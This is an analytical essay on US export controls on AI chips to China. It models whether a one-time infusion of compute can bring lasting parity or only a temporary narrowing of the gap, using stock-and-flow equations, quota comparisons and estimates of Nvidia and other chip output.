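# Catching up in AI compute when the leading and trailing states both keep building

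## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialised chips, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China. China's access to these chips has widened and narrowed several times since then, and it narrowed twice within a week in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia, the largest designer of such chips, had stopped shipping those that the US government had licensed for Chinese buyers, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. Two days after that announcement, a US rule took effect that requires a licence for chips going into data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

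When a temporary supply of chips ends, the chips a Chinese company has bought stay in its data centre and keep working for years. Rented capacity goes when the contract ends, although the tenant keeps any models it trained in the meantime. American companies keep buying chips throughout. The question is how a one-time addition to the trailing state's AI compute (its processing capacity for training and running AI models) would affect the gap between the two states. Such an addition, called an infusion, might bring lasting parity, meaning that the two sides draw level and stay level without further help. Or it might bring only a transient narrowing, after which the gap reopens. The same question would arise if Washington lifted its ban altogether, or if China drew on a large stockpile.

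### What an AI chip is

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that a customer buys. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, describes the package in an analysis of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. A processor, or logic die, does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it holds the numbers that make up the model and passes them to the processor over thousands of fine wires. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking layers of ordinary computer memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, contains two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM.

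Either the processor or the memory can limit a chip's speed, depending on the work. When a chatbot answers a question, the chip first reads the user's text, a stage called prefill. This takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data fetched, so the processor's speed is the limit. The chip then writes the answer a fragment at a time, and for every fragment it must read the model's numbers from memory again. A faster processor helps little here if the memory can't supply data fast enough. Huawei has built its 2026 product line around this difference, selling one processor in two versions. The Ascend 950PR, which Huawei intends for prefill, has slower memory that moves 1.6 terabytes a second, while the 950DT's memory moves 4 terabytes a second, which suits the writing stage.

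The two parts also limit how many chips a country can make. A processor die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, and larger dies are more likely to contain defects, so manufacturers make processors faster mainly by packing transistors more tightly. US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print transistors, out of China, and Chinese factories pack transistors about half as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors. HBM is the tighter constraint for now. Chinese memory makers have only begun to produce it in quantity, and processors are of little use without it. Epoch AI expects the main constraint on Huawei to start shifting from memory to chip performance by 2028.

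The value of an infusion therefore depends on what is imported. A finished chip avoids both bottlenecks, while HBM relieves only one, and the buyer still has to pair it with a Chinese processor.

### Counting chips of unequal strength

Chip counts are a misleading measure of compute because some chips are much faster than others. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but less than 4 per cent as much compute. Analysts therefore convert each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides the chip's speed by the H100's, measuring both in operations per second on numbers stored in eight bits, a common format for AI work. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations a second and Huawei's Ascend 950 about 1,000 trillion, so an Ascend 950 counts as roughly half an H100e.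 If an older chip does not support the eight-bit format, Epoch AI compares the two chips on sixteen-bit numbers instead.

The unit is convenient because it turns a mixed fleet into one number, but it compares specifications on paper and leaves out a good deal.

Memory is the most obvious omission from the H100e measure. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT in a four-bit format but only twice its memory bandwidth, so the Huawei chip is much closer on work limited by memory bandwidth than the H100e figure implies. The omission also matters for imports, because Nvidia's H200, the main chip in the licensed sales of 2026, has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, yet still counts as one H100e.

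Networking is also left out. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, and processors sit idle while they wait for data from elsewhere in the system. Nvidia links 72 chips so that all of them can exchange data at full speed. Huawei plans to link as many as 8,192, which partly compensates for its weaker chips, but data moving between distant chips has to cross shared connections that may be congested. It is hard to judge how well this works in practice because Huawei does not publish the necessary measurements.

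Software also affects how much work a chip can do. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced nearly five times as much text per chip after a change in the program that served the model. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

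H100e understates Huawei's chips by ignoring memory and overstates them by ignoring software. Epoch AI judges that the chips probably deliver less in use than their H100e figure suggests. If that is right, an H100e of imported Nvidia chips is more useful to a Chinese developer than an H100e of domestic ones, at least while the software gap lasts. A count in H100e would then somewhat understate what imported Nvidia chips add.

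### Stock and flow

The stock is all the working AI compute that a state's developers can use on a given date. The flow is the compute the state adds over a period, usually a year. Most confusion about infusions comes from comparing a stock with a flow. An example with two delivery companies shows why.

Suppose the larger company owns 100 vans and buys 50 more each year, while the smaller owns 20 and buys 5. The larger fleet is five times the size of the smaller. If someone gives the smaller company 30 vans, it owns 50, and the ratio immediately falls from five to two. But both companies keep buying at the same rate as before, so the ratio rises again. After two years the fleets are 200 and 60, a ratio of 3.3, and after six years they are 400 and 80, which brings the ratio back to five.

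The gift helped the smaller company. Without it, the ratio after six years would have been eight, and the company would have had 30 fewer vans the whole time. But the gift could not hold the ratio at two. Over a long enough period, the ratio of the fleets drifts towards the ratio of the purchases, which here is ten, and a one-time gift doesn't change that.

Vans also wear out. The 30 gift vans arrived together, so they will be scrapped at about the same time, and the smaller company normally buys too few vans to replace them. AI chips wear out too, and an owner may also switch off an old chip that still works because a newer one does far more with the same electricity. The retirement rate is the share of a stock that drops out each year for either reason. Since a new van may carry several times the load of an old one, it makes sense to count carrying capacity rather than vans. H100-equivalents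 measure the capacity of a stock of chips in the same way.

### US export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. Since November 2023 sellers have also needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, a requirement restated in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes these rules. Controls on HBM followed in December 2024. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China, but three months later it again allowed exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the limits, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the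 stronger H200, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January and capped shipments of each such chip to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Chinese companies could still get around the controls through remote access, which means renting chips located in another country. They used chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and the rule of November 2026 is meant to stop this.

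### Two expectations

One view is that an infusion of chips lets the trailing state catch up. The infusion changes the ratio of compute between the two states immediately. A state that is short of compute also gains more from each additional chip than a state with plenty, because its developers can use the chip for work they would otherwise have had to postpone. China's memory makers are expanding fast, and if domestic production becomes large by the end of the decade, Chinese developers need to rely on foreign chips only until then. More compute may also lead to better models and higher revenue, and so to more money for the next purchase of chips. US officials have evidently not dismissed the possibility of catching up, since one stated aim of the January 2026 rule is to ensure that the computing capabilities of the country receiving the chips do not exceed those of the United States.

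The opposing view is that the leader keeps buying, and its purchases soon far exceed whatever the trailing state has received. Epoch AI's figures give this considerable support. In one calculation, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it, a quantity Epoch AI considers implausible. Even then, Huawei's output is only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's that year. This compares two companies rather than two states, and Nvidia sells to buyers in many countries, while Huawei is not the only Chinese designer. It also covers one year's output and doesn't directly measure accumulated stocks. But the gap is so large that it could remain even after large corrections.

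Beijing's conduct does not fit the first view well. AsiaOne reports that China has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, even as Chinese companies face growing demand for computing. A government confident that foreign chips would bring lasting parity would have little reason to restrict them. Officials may fear that imports would hurt the domestic industry, whose chips improve as Chinese developers use them and report their faults. Epoch AI describes such a feedback loop between Huawei and Chinese AI companies, but says that it is still at an early stage and that those companies use Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

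### The facts that would decide between them

Much of the disagreement is about quantities. The size of the infusion means little unless it is compared with what the leading state adds in a year. If the infusion equals four months of the leader's additions, and the trailing state adds little of its own, the absolute gap returns to its old size in a little over four months. The ratio between the stocks takes longer to recover, as it did for the vans. How much longer depends on how large the trailing state's stock was at the start and how quickly both sides retire old chips.

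It also matters whether the supply happens only once. Thirty vans every year would be a flow, which can change where the ratio ends up. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not give a reason for the November halt or say whether it was permanent, so it is not yet clear that even the most recent case is an infusion in the strict sense.

Governments care about compute only as a means to better models. A given gap in compute may correspond to a long or a short capability lag, which is the number of months by which the trailing state's best models follow the leader's. An infusion of compute could still shorten that lag for a time, even if its effect on the compute figures fades.

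The hardest fact to establish is whether an infusion changes what the two sides do afterwards. If both keep building as they would have without it, and the leader adds more each year than the trailing state, the second view follows arithmetically, however large the infusion is. The first view holds only if the infusion makes the trailing state's own additions grow faster or the leader's slow down. Either is possible. TSMC makes H200s for Chinese buyers as well as chips for American ones, so the January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.

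## Set up the model: stocks, flows and a one-time infusion

The two delivery companies bought the same number of vans every year, but buyers of AI chips have been buying more each year than the year before. When the leader's purchases grow, a one-time gift to the trailing side becomes insignificant much sooner. We can calculate how much sooner with a little algebra, but the answer depends on which of three reasonable definitions of the gap we use.

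### Ratio, difference and lag

Let L be the leading state's stock of compute and T the trailing state's. The compute ratio is L/T, and the absolute difference is L − T. The compute lag is the time since the leader had as much compute as the trailing state has now. If the leader's stock has been growing at a steady rate g_L, the lag equals

ln(L/T) / g_L

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the growth rate is continuous, so a stock growing at rate g is exp(g) times as large after a year. The term exp(g) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power g. A stock that doubles every year has a growth rate of ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula comes from setting the leader's stock s years ago, L·exp(−g_L·s), equal to T and solving for s, which is the lag.

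If the leading state has a stock of 100 that doubles every year and the trailing state has a stock of 10, the ratio is 10, the difference is 90 and the lag is 3.3 years.

Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, worked out how the three measures relate, using wages and regional development as examples. For a given ratio, the lag is shorter when growth is faster. Life expectancy grows slowly, so even a small gap can mean a long lag. Sicherl (2013), in *Gender Differences in Life Expectancy in the EU*, calculated that women's life expectancy in the European Union was less than 8 per cent above men's in 2010, but that women had reached the men's 2010 figure 27 years earlier, in 1983. AI compute grows much faster, and a tenfold ratio can go with a lag of only two or three years.

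The measures can also differ on whether a gap is closing. Suppose the leader doubles from 100 to 200 in a year while the trailing state triples from 10 to 30. The ratio falls from 10 to 6.7 and the lag from 3.3 years to 2.7, but the difference nearly doubles, from 90 to 170. Or suppose both states slow from doubling every year to growing by 50% a year. The ratio stays at 10, but the lag lengthens by about five months a year until it reaches 5.7 years, because the leader now takes that long to grow tenfold.

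American policy proposals sometimes mix these measures. In a 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed that the United States hold China's total compute to 10 per cent of its own. He also called for an "ever-widening gap". Both are possible only if the gap means the difference, since a fixed share of 10 per cent keeps the ratio at ten. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also refers to widening the "absolute compute gap". The difference matters because it is the extra work the leader can do. But when the leader is growing fast, the difference often widens even while the trailing state is catching up, so the ratio and the lag are better measures of catching up.

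The lag measures how long ago the leader had the trailing state's current stock, but it is easy to misread as a forecast of when the trailing state will catch up. With stocks of 100 and 10 again, if the leader's stock doubles every year and the trailing state's grows 2.5-fold, the lag is 3.3 years. The trailing state needs 2.5 years to reach the leader's current stock of 100, but the leader's stock also grows in that time, so drawing level takes 10.3 years. Sicherl's formula for the time to draw level is ln(L/T) divided by the difference between the two growth rates. If the trailing state grows no faster than the leader, it never draws level.

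### The stock equations and the infusion

Each state adds chips and retires others. With A for yearly additions and d for the retirement rate, the stocks change at these rates:

dL/dt = A_L − d·L

dT/dt = A_T − d·T

The retirement rate, d, is probably small compared with recent growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI mostly rents its computing on long contracts, and the chips stay in its fleet for several years. Analysts often leave retirements out. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a world total of more than 15 million H100e by adding up chips sold or delivered, which amounts to setting d at zero.

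Now assume that without an infusion both stocks grow at steady rates, g_L and g_T. If the leader has L0 today, it has L0·exp(g_L·t) after t years. To grow at this rate, it must add (g_L + d)·L a year, of which d·L replaces retired chips and g_L·L expands the stock. The trailing state starts from T0 and grows in the same way at rate g_T.

At time zero the trailing state receives an infusion of size J. The crucial assumption is that nothing else changes: both states go on adding exactly what they would have added anyway. The extra chips then drop out at the retirement rate, and J·exp(−d·t) of them remain after t years. The trailing state's stock is therefore

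T = T0·exp(g_T·t) + J·exp(−d·t)

and dividing by the leader's stock gives

T/L = r0·exp((g_T − g_L)·t) + (J/L0)·exp(−(g_L + d)·t)

where r0 is T0/L0, the trailing state's stock as a fraction of the leader's just before delivery. T/L is the compute ratio turned upside down, which is more convenient here because its two parts simply add. The part with r0 is what would have happened anyway. The part with J is the infusion's whole contribution.

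That contribution shrinks at the rate g_L + d because the leader's compute grows and the infused chips retire. It therefore halves every ln 2/(g_L + d) years, however fast the trailing state builds.

The half-life doesn't depend on the size of the infusion either. Doubling the infusion doubles its initial effect, which then halves on the same schedule, so the effect takes exactly one half-life longer to fall to any given level.

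Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the leader's compute grew at that rate, an infusion's contribution relative to the leader's stock would halve every seven months. If a tenth of the imported chips were also retired each year, the half-life would be 6.4 months, so retirements hardly matter when growth is that fast. They matter more if the leader grows by only half each year, when the same retirements cut the half-life from about 20 months to 16.

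Economists use the same equation to describe how an economy's capital stock returns to its long-run level. A University of Copenhagen lecture note gives a realistic speed of about 2 per cent of the remaining gap a year, which means the gap halves in about 35 years. A windfall of ordinary capital may therefore affect a country's economy for a generation.

The two outcomes in dispute are a transient narrowing, in which L/T drops at delivery and rises again as the infusion's contribution fades, and lasting parity, in which L/T reaches about one and stays there with no further infusion. Because the part with J always tends to zero, the long-run ratio is the same as it would have been without the infusion. An infusion therefore cannot create lasting parity if growth is unchanged on both sides, even if it is large enough to put the trailing state ahead on the day it arrives.

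### An example in round numbers

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the trailing state has 10, both stocks double every year, and neither state retires any chips. The trailing state then receives a one-time infusion of 10 more units.

| | Leader | Trailing state | Difference | Ratio | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the infusion | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| On delivery | 100 | 20 | 80 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
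| After one year | 200 | 30 | 170 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| After two years | 400 | 50 | 350 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| After three years | 800 | 90 | 710 | 8.9 | 3.2 |

The infusion of 10 units doubles the trailing state's stock. Since the leader's stock takes a year to double, this initially shortens the lag by exactly a year. That reduction shrinks to seven months after one year and two months after three. All 10 units remain, so the gap in units stays 10 smaller than it would have been, and by that measure the benefit is permanent. But those 10 units fall from a tenth of the leader's stock at the start to an eightieth after three years.

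Even a much bigger infusion would close the gap only temporarily. Ninety units would bring the two states level, but the ratio between them would be 1.8 a year later and 4.7 after three years.

Timing also matters, because the effect of J depends on its size relative to the leader's stock at delivery. If the 10 units came a year late, the leader's stock would be 200 and the units would have half the effect. An infusion that arrives in instalments works like several smaller ones delivered at different times, and the later ones have less effect per unit.

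### When the two states grow at different rates

The example assumed equal growth, so the ratio returned to its starting value. In the next table, the leader still doubles every year, but the trailing state's growth varies. The table shows the compute ratio after the same infusion of 10 and, in brackets, the ratio without the infusion.

| Years after delivery | Trailing state grows 1.5-fold a year | Trailing state doubles every year | Trailing state grows 2.5-fold a year |
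|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 (10.0) | 5.0 (10.0) | 5.0 (10.0) |
| 1 | 8.0 (13.3) | 6.7 (10.0) | 5.7 (8.0) |
| 2 | 12.3 (17.8) | 8.0 (10.0) | 5.5 (6.4) |
| 3 | 18.3 (23.7) | 8.9 (10.0) | 4.8 (5.1) |
| 5 | 37.2 (42.1) | 9.7 (10.0) | 3.2 (3.3) |

If the trailing state's compute grows more slowly than the leader's, the ratio returns to its old value of ten after about eighteen months and keeps rising, so the infusion only delays the widening of the gap.

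If the trailing state grows faster, it does catch up. But the ratio first rises after delivery, from 5 to about 5.7 over fifteen months, and then falls for good. An observer in the first year would see the gap reopening and might conclude that the trailing state was losing. This temporary reopening happens whenever J/T0 is greater than (g_T − g_L)/(g_L + d), that is, when the infusion is large compared with the trailing state's growth advantage.

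Without the infusion, the trailing state in this case overtakes the leader after 10.3 years. With it, overtaking comes about three hours earlier. By then the leader has roughly 128,000 units, so an extra 10 for the trailing state makes almost no difference. The shift in the date is approximately the infusion's contribution to T/L at that moment divided by the difference in growth rates, and the contribution is very small by then because it has halved ten times.

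An infusion shortly before overtaking has a larger effect. If the trailing state receives an infusion equal to a tenth of the leader's stock when it is a year from drawing level, it overtakes more than three months sooner. But by then, a tenth of the leader's stock is about 640 times as many units as it was at the start.

Parity is also momentary in this case, because with constant growth rates the trailing state draws level and then pulls ahead. The two states would stay level only if their growth rates became equal at about the same time as their stocks.

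Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world AI compute, measured by electrical power, will rise from about 11 per cent to about 15 per cent by 2031. This means that China's compute would grow about 6 per cent a year faster than the world's over five years. At that pace, China would take more than 35 years to close a tenfold gap with a leader whose compute grew in line with the world's.

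### One delivery or a yearly quota

A government that wants to let some chips through can allow a single delivery, a fixed number every year, or a number that rises with its own purchases. In a growing market, these policies have very different results.

With a fixed quota of q units a year and no retirements, the extra stock after t years is q·t. This grows linearly, while the leader's stock grows exponentially. The extra stock therefore peaks as a fraction of the leader's stock after 1/g_L years, then declines towards zero. For a leader that doubles every year, the peak comes after about seventeen months. The effect of a fixed quota on the ratio thus fades like that of a one-time infusion, but over a longer period.

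A proportional quota gives the trailing state a share s of whatever the leader adds each year. The extra stock as a fraction of the leader's is then

s·(1 − exp(−(g_L + d)·t))

which climbs towards s and stays there. The exponent is the same as for the single infusion, so a proportional quota comes into effect at the speed at which a single infusion wears off.

In the table below, the leading state starts at 100 and the trailing state at 10, and both double every year. Each policy begins with a delivery of 10. The fixed quota then adds 10 every year, and the proportional quota adds a tenth of the leader's purchases.

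| Years after first delivery | Ratio with a single infusion | Ratio with a fixed quota | Ratio with a proportional quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 5.0 |

Holding the ratio at five requires the trailing state to import far more. After ten years, it has imported 10 units under the single infusion, 110 under the fixed quota and more than 10,000 under the proportional quota.

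The last column follows from a general rule that, to hold a given share of the leader's stock, the trailing state must add that same share of the leader's additions each year. If T is always a fifth of L, the trailing state's retirements and growth are each a fifth of the leader's, so its additions, which are the sum of the two, are also a fifth. In the example, the leader adds 100, 200 and 400 units in the first three years, so the trailing state must add 20, 40 and 80. Its own production supplies half, and imports have to cover the rest.

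A quota set as a proportion of sales can still work like a one-time infusion. The January 2026 cap, for example, is half of American sales of each chip. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that American buyers moved on to newer chips in early 2025, so cumulative American purchases of the H200 have barely risen since. The cap on H200s is therefore nearly fixed. CNAS estimates it at about 890,000 H200 equivalents, including chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, and expects little increase.

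If the same rule instead covered chips that Americans are still buying in growing numbers, a quota of half of all American purchases, measured in compute, would eventually pull the ratio down to 2 to 1 or less. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) call a ratio of 2 to 1 too generous. They estimate that the present ratio is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and suggest that Washington aim for about 8 or 9 to 1.

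A target for the whole ratio, like theirs or Moolenaar's 10 per cent, also counts the chips that China makes itself, so permitted imports are whatever remains of the target after domestic production. If China's own additions rise above the target share of American additions, permitted imports fall to zero and export policy can no longer hold the ratio. The bill in House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards* would instead limit quality, letting exporters sell chips up to 110 per cent as good as those China can produce at scale. A quality limit does not in itself determine how much compute China could accumulate.

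Phillips-Robins and Tan worry that officials will misjudge China's stock and approve too many chips one year, with effects that last as long as the chips do. In the model, such a mistake is an unintended infusion. If officials did not repeat it and the leader kept growing at recent rates, the extra chips' contribution to the ratio would halve in well under a year, even though the chips would keep working for years. A bias that recurred every year would be much more serious, because it would act as a proportional quota.

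### What published models add

The two states in this model do not learn from or respond to each other. Other models include such interactions, but none discussed here directly treats a one-time infusion of compute.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower in AI whose compute grows exponentially, as here, but it also includes diffusion. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. In Gan's baseline, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped, because towards the end it has to rely on its own slower research.

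In that baseline, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, and the pace of a country's own research rises with the square root of its compute. Under these assumptions, doubling the follower's research compute would speed up its own research by 41 per cent but its total progress by only about 8 per cent at first. The effect on total progress would grow as diffusion faded. Gan reports a similar pattern for restrictions, in which halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9.

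Gan also finds that if both sides pause their work on capabilities but keep installing chips, the gap between their models stays the same. After two years, however, a follower that cheated would need 5.7 months to catch up instead of 12, because it could use a much larger stock of chips. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and calls the inputs illustrative. The share that comes from diffusion follows from those inputs, and nobody has measured it.

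The idea that laggards grow by borrowing is much older. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, proposed it for productivity. In the notation of Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a follower grows at its own rate g plus a bonus c·(M/F − 1), where F is the follower's productivity and M the leader's. The further behind the follower is, the bigger the bonus. If the leader grows at rate g_m, the fraction F/M settles at

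c / (c + g_m − g)

wherever it started. Any initial distance from that level shrinks at the rate c + g_m − g. A sudden gift of productivity would therefore fade exponentially, just as an infusion of chips does. What differs is the end state. A follower that is slower at innovating still ends up at a constant fraction of the leader, because ideas go on flowing to it, whereas in the compute model a slower-growing state falls behind without limit. Chips do not spread by copying.

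Benhabib and Spiegel also examined a version in which borrowing becomes harder when the follower is very far behind. In that version, a follower with too little education keeps falling further behind. They tested both versions on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the second fit the data better. It implied that 27 countries had too little schooling to keep up with the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind. In both versions, the follower's starting level has no effect on its eventual growth rate, but schooling does because it changes how fast the country can absorb ideas. For chips, the parallel to more schooling would be an infusion that improved the trailing state's ability to build or buy more of them.

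Arms-race models add the rival's response. Lewis Richardson's classical equations, which Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, extend, describe two countries with armament levels x and y:

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h

Each side arms in response to the other's level, with strengths k and l. Upkeep costs slow each side's buildup, with strengths a and b, and the constants g and h represent hostility between them. The two levels settle at an equilibrium if a·b is greater than k·l, meaning that the combined restraint from upkeep costs is stronger than the combined response to the other side's arms.

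Suppose a and b are both 1 per year and k and l are both 0.5. The race is stable, and the imbalance created by a one-time gift of arms to one side fades. Because the other side builds in response, the imbalance shrinks at a rate of a + k, or 1.5, rather than the rate of 1 that upkeep alone would cause. If a leading state reacted to an infusion of chips in this way, the half-life in the compute model would be too long.

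Slow reactions can upset the balance. Faria and Martynyuk let each side act on out-of-date information. With the same numbers, their formula shows that the two countries no longer settle down if the delay exceeds about 1.05 years. An earlier analysis by Hill had put the limit three times as high. Deciding on a new data centre and building it can easily take more than a year, so the result may be relevant to AI compute. But the equations describe countries that arm out of fear, whereas AI companies buy chips mainly to serve customers and train models. Richardson's model also leaves out steady growth, which is the main thing that erodes an infusion.

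A temporary supply could have a permanent effect if there were a threshold to cross. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recounts how Intriligator and Brito built arms-race models of this kind, asking when a build-up pushes the system over a boundary from which it does not return. The compute model contains no such boundary. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) sketches a mechanism that might produce one, in which new capacity arrives after a delay and meeting the demand for AI creates more demand, which calls for still more capacity. A rival may also try to stop the process. The account is qualitative and gives no growth rates, but it points to the assumption that matters most, that the infusion does not change later additions.

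### Where constant exponential growth fails

Constant growth rates keep the algebra simple and may be a fair approximation over a few years, but there are already signs that they will not hold. When a stock grows at a constant exponential rate, yearly additions grow at that rate too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7-fold. If installations kept growing 2.7-fold a year, the stock would grow only 2.8-fold in 2026, ignoring retirements, and its growth would continue to slow towards 2.7-fold a year.

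Money is likely to be a tighter limit. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and that accelerating compute production further would require dramatic economic changes. The trailing state's growth is unlikely to be smooth either, since its output may jump when a new factory opens and stall when a foreign supplier drops out.

The central result doesn't require constant growth. Whatever path the leader's stock follows, the infusion's contribution to T/L at time t is J·exp(−d·t) divided by the leader's stock then. Retirements aside, this contribution halves each time the leader's stock doubles, whether the doubling takes seven months or five years. If the leader added the same amount every year, each doubling would take longer than the last, and the contribution would shrink more and more slowly, as it did with the vans.

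If the leader's stock stopped growing, only retirements would reduce the infusion's contribution. If the retirement rate were 0.2 a year, the contribution would take three and a half years to halve. The assumption that a constant share of chips retires each year would then matter a good deal. If the imported chips all retired at about the same time, like the gift vans, the contribution would stay nearly level for some years and then vanish.

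## Estimate how fast the leading state adds compute

In the model, an infusion fades at the rate g_L + d, where g_L is the growth rate of the leader's stock and d is the retirement rate. Chip sales are the best evidence of how fast the American stock is growing. They also show how many H100e the United States adds in a year, and any delivery to China can be compared with that number.

### What Nvidia makes

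A year's chip sales, converted into H100e, give the compute added that year. Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI expects it to sell 5.9 million in 2026, with a combined compute of about 23 million H100e, or 3.9 H100e per chip.

Nvidia's revenue provides a rough check on the chip count. At about $40,000 per B300, 5.9 million chips would bring in $236 billion. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July (Global News, *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B*), and its total revenue was $115.8 billion in the next quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Those two quarters alone come to around $200 billion. Some of that revenue comes from networking equipment, but 5.9 million still looks more likely to be too low than too high.

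The average of 3.9 H100e per chip may be too high, an error in the other direction. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, count for about 2.5 H100e each, so the average depends on the newer Rubin chips. By Epoch AI's performance figures, a Rubin counts for roughly nine H100e, so about 1.3 million of the year's chips would have to be Rubins to reach the average. Nvidia recorded no Rubin revenue before August and $20 billion in the quarter to October, enough for half a million chips at the B300's price and fewer if Rubins cost more. To reach 1.3 million, production would have to climb steeply in the last two months of the year. The two errors would partly cancel, so 23 million H100e is a reasonable figure to work with.

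Epoch AI bases its forecast for later years on memory. It multiplies the world's expected output of HBM by Nvidia's assumed share (52 per cent in 2026 and 44 per cent in 2027 and 2028), divides by the memory in each chip to get the number of chips, and multiplies that by the speed of each chip. The result is nearly 100 million H100e a year by 2028, which means Nvidia's output would grow about 2.1-fold a year.

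Faster processors account for more of that growth than extra memory does. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's chips provide about 14 H100e per thousand gigabytes of HBM in 2026. By 2028 most of Nvidia's output should be the Rubin Ultra, for which Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes of memory and a speed equivalent to nine or ten H100e, or about 37 H100e per thousand gigabytes. Nvidia could therefore quadruple its compute output with only about 65 per cent more memory.

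The Rubin Ultra's design is still uncertain. Early reports described a terabyte of memory, while more recent ones mention as little as 192 gigabytes, and its speed could be anywhere from one to two times Rubin's. If Nvidia put twice the assumed memory in each chip, the same memory supply would make half as many chips.

Epoch AI also compares the two companies' output by memory bandwidth, and its figures imply that Nvidia's roughly quadruples on that measure too. This suggests that the forecast isn't inflated by chips with less memory relative to their computing power, even though H100e ignores memory.

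### Google, Amazon and AMD

Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the compute that the main chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google was next with its TPUs, AI chips that it designs and Broadcom produces. Somala and You (2026) estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the compute of the previous quarter's shipments.

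The table gives estimates for all of 2026 in millions of H100e. The estimate for Google assumes that first-quarter shipments matched those in the second quarter and that fourth-quarter shipments will match those in the third. The estimates for AMD and Amazon start from the end of 2025 and assume growth at the market's rate, about 2.5-fold a year.

| Designer | Last quarter of 2025 | Whole of 2026 |
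|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3.0 | 23 |
| Google | 1.0 | 6 |
| AMD | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Amazon | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Total | 4.4 | about 32 |

Huawei's output of just under a million brings the world total to about 33 million H100e. A different calculation gives the same answer. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. That stock tripled during the year, so about 13 million of it was new. If annual sales grow 2.5-fold, they will reach about 33 million in 2026. Both calculations use much the same sales data, so their agreement is little evidence that the data are right. For most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the 90 per cent interval is about twice the bottom.

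### What Americans own and what one developer can use

Nvidia sells to many countries, so its output does not measure how much compute the United States adds. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The estimate uses customs records and counts chips by location.

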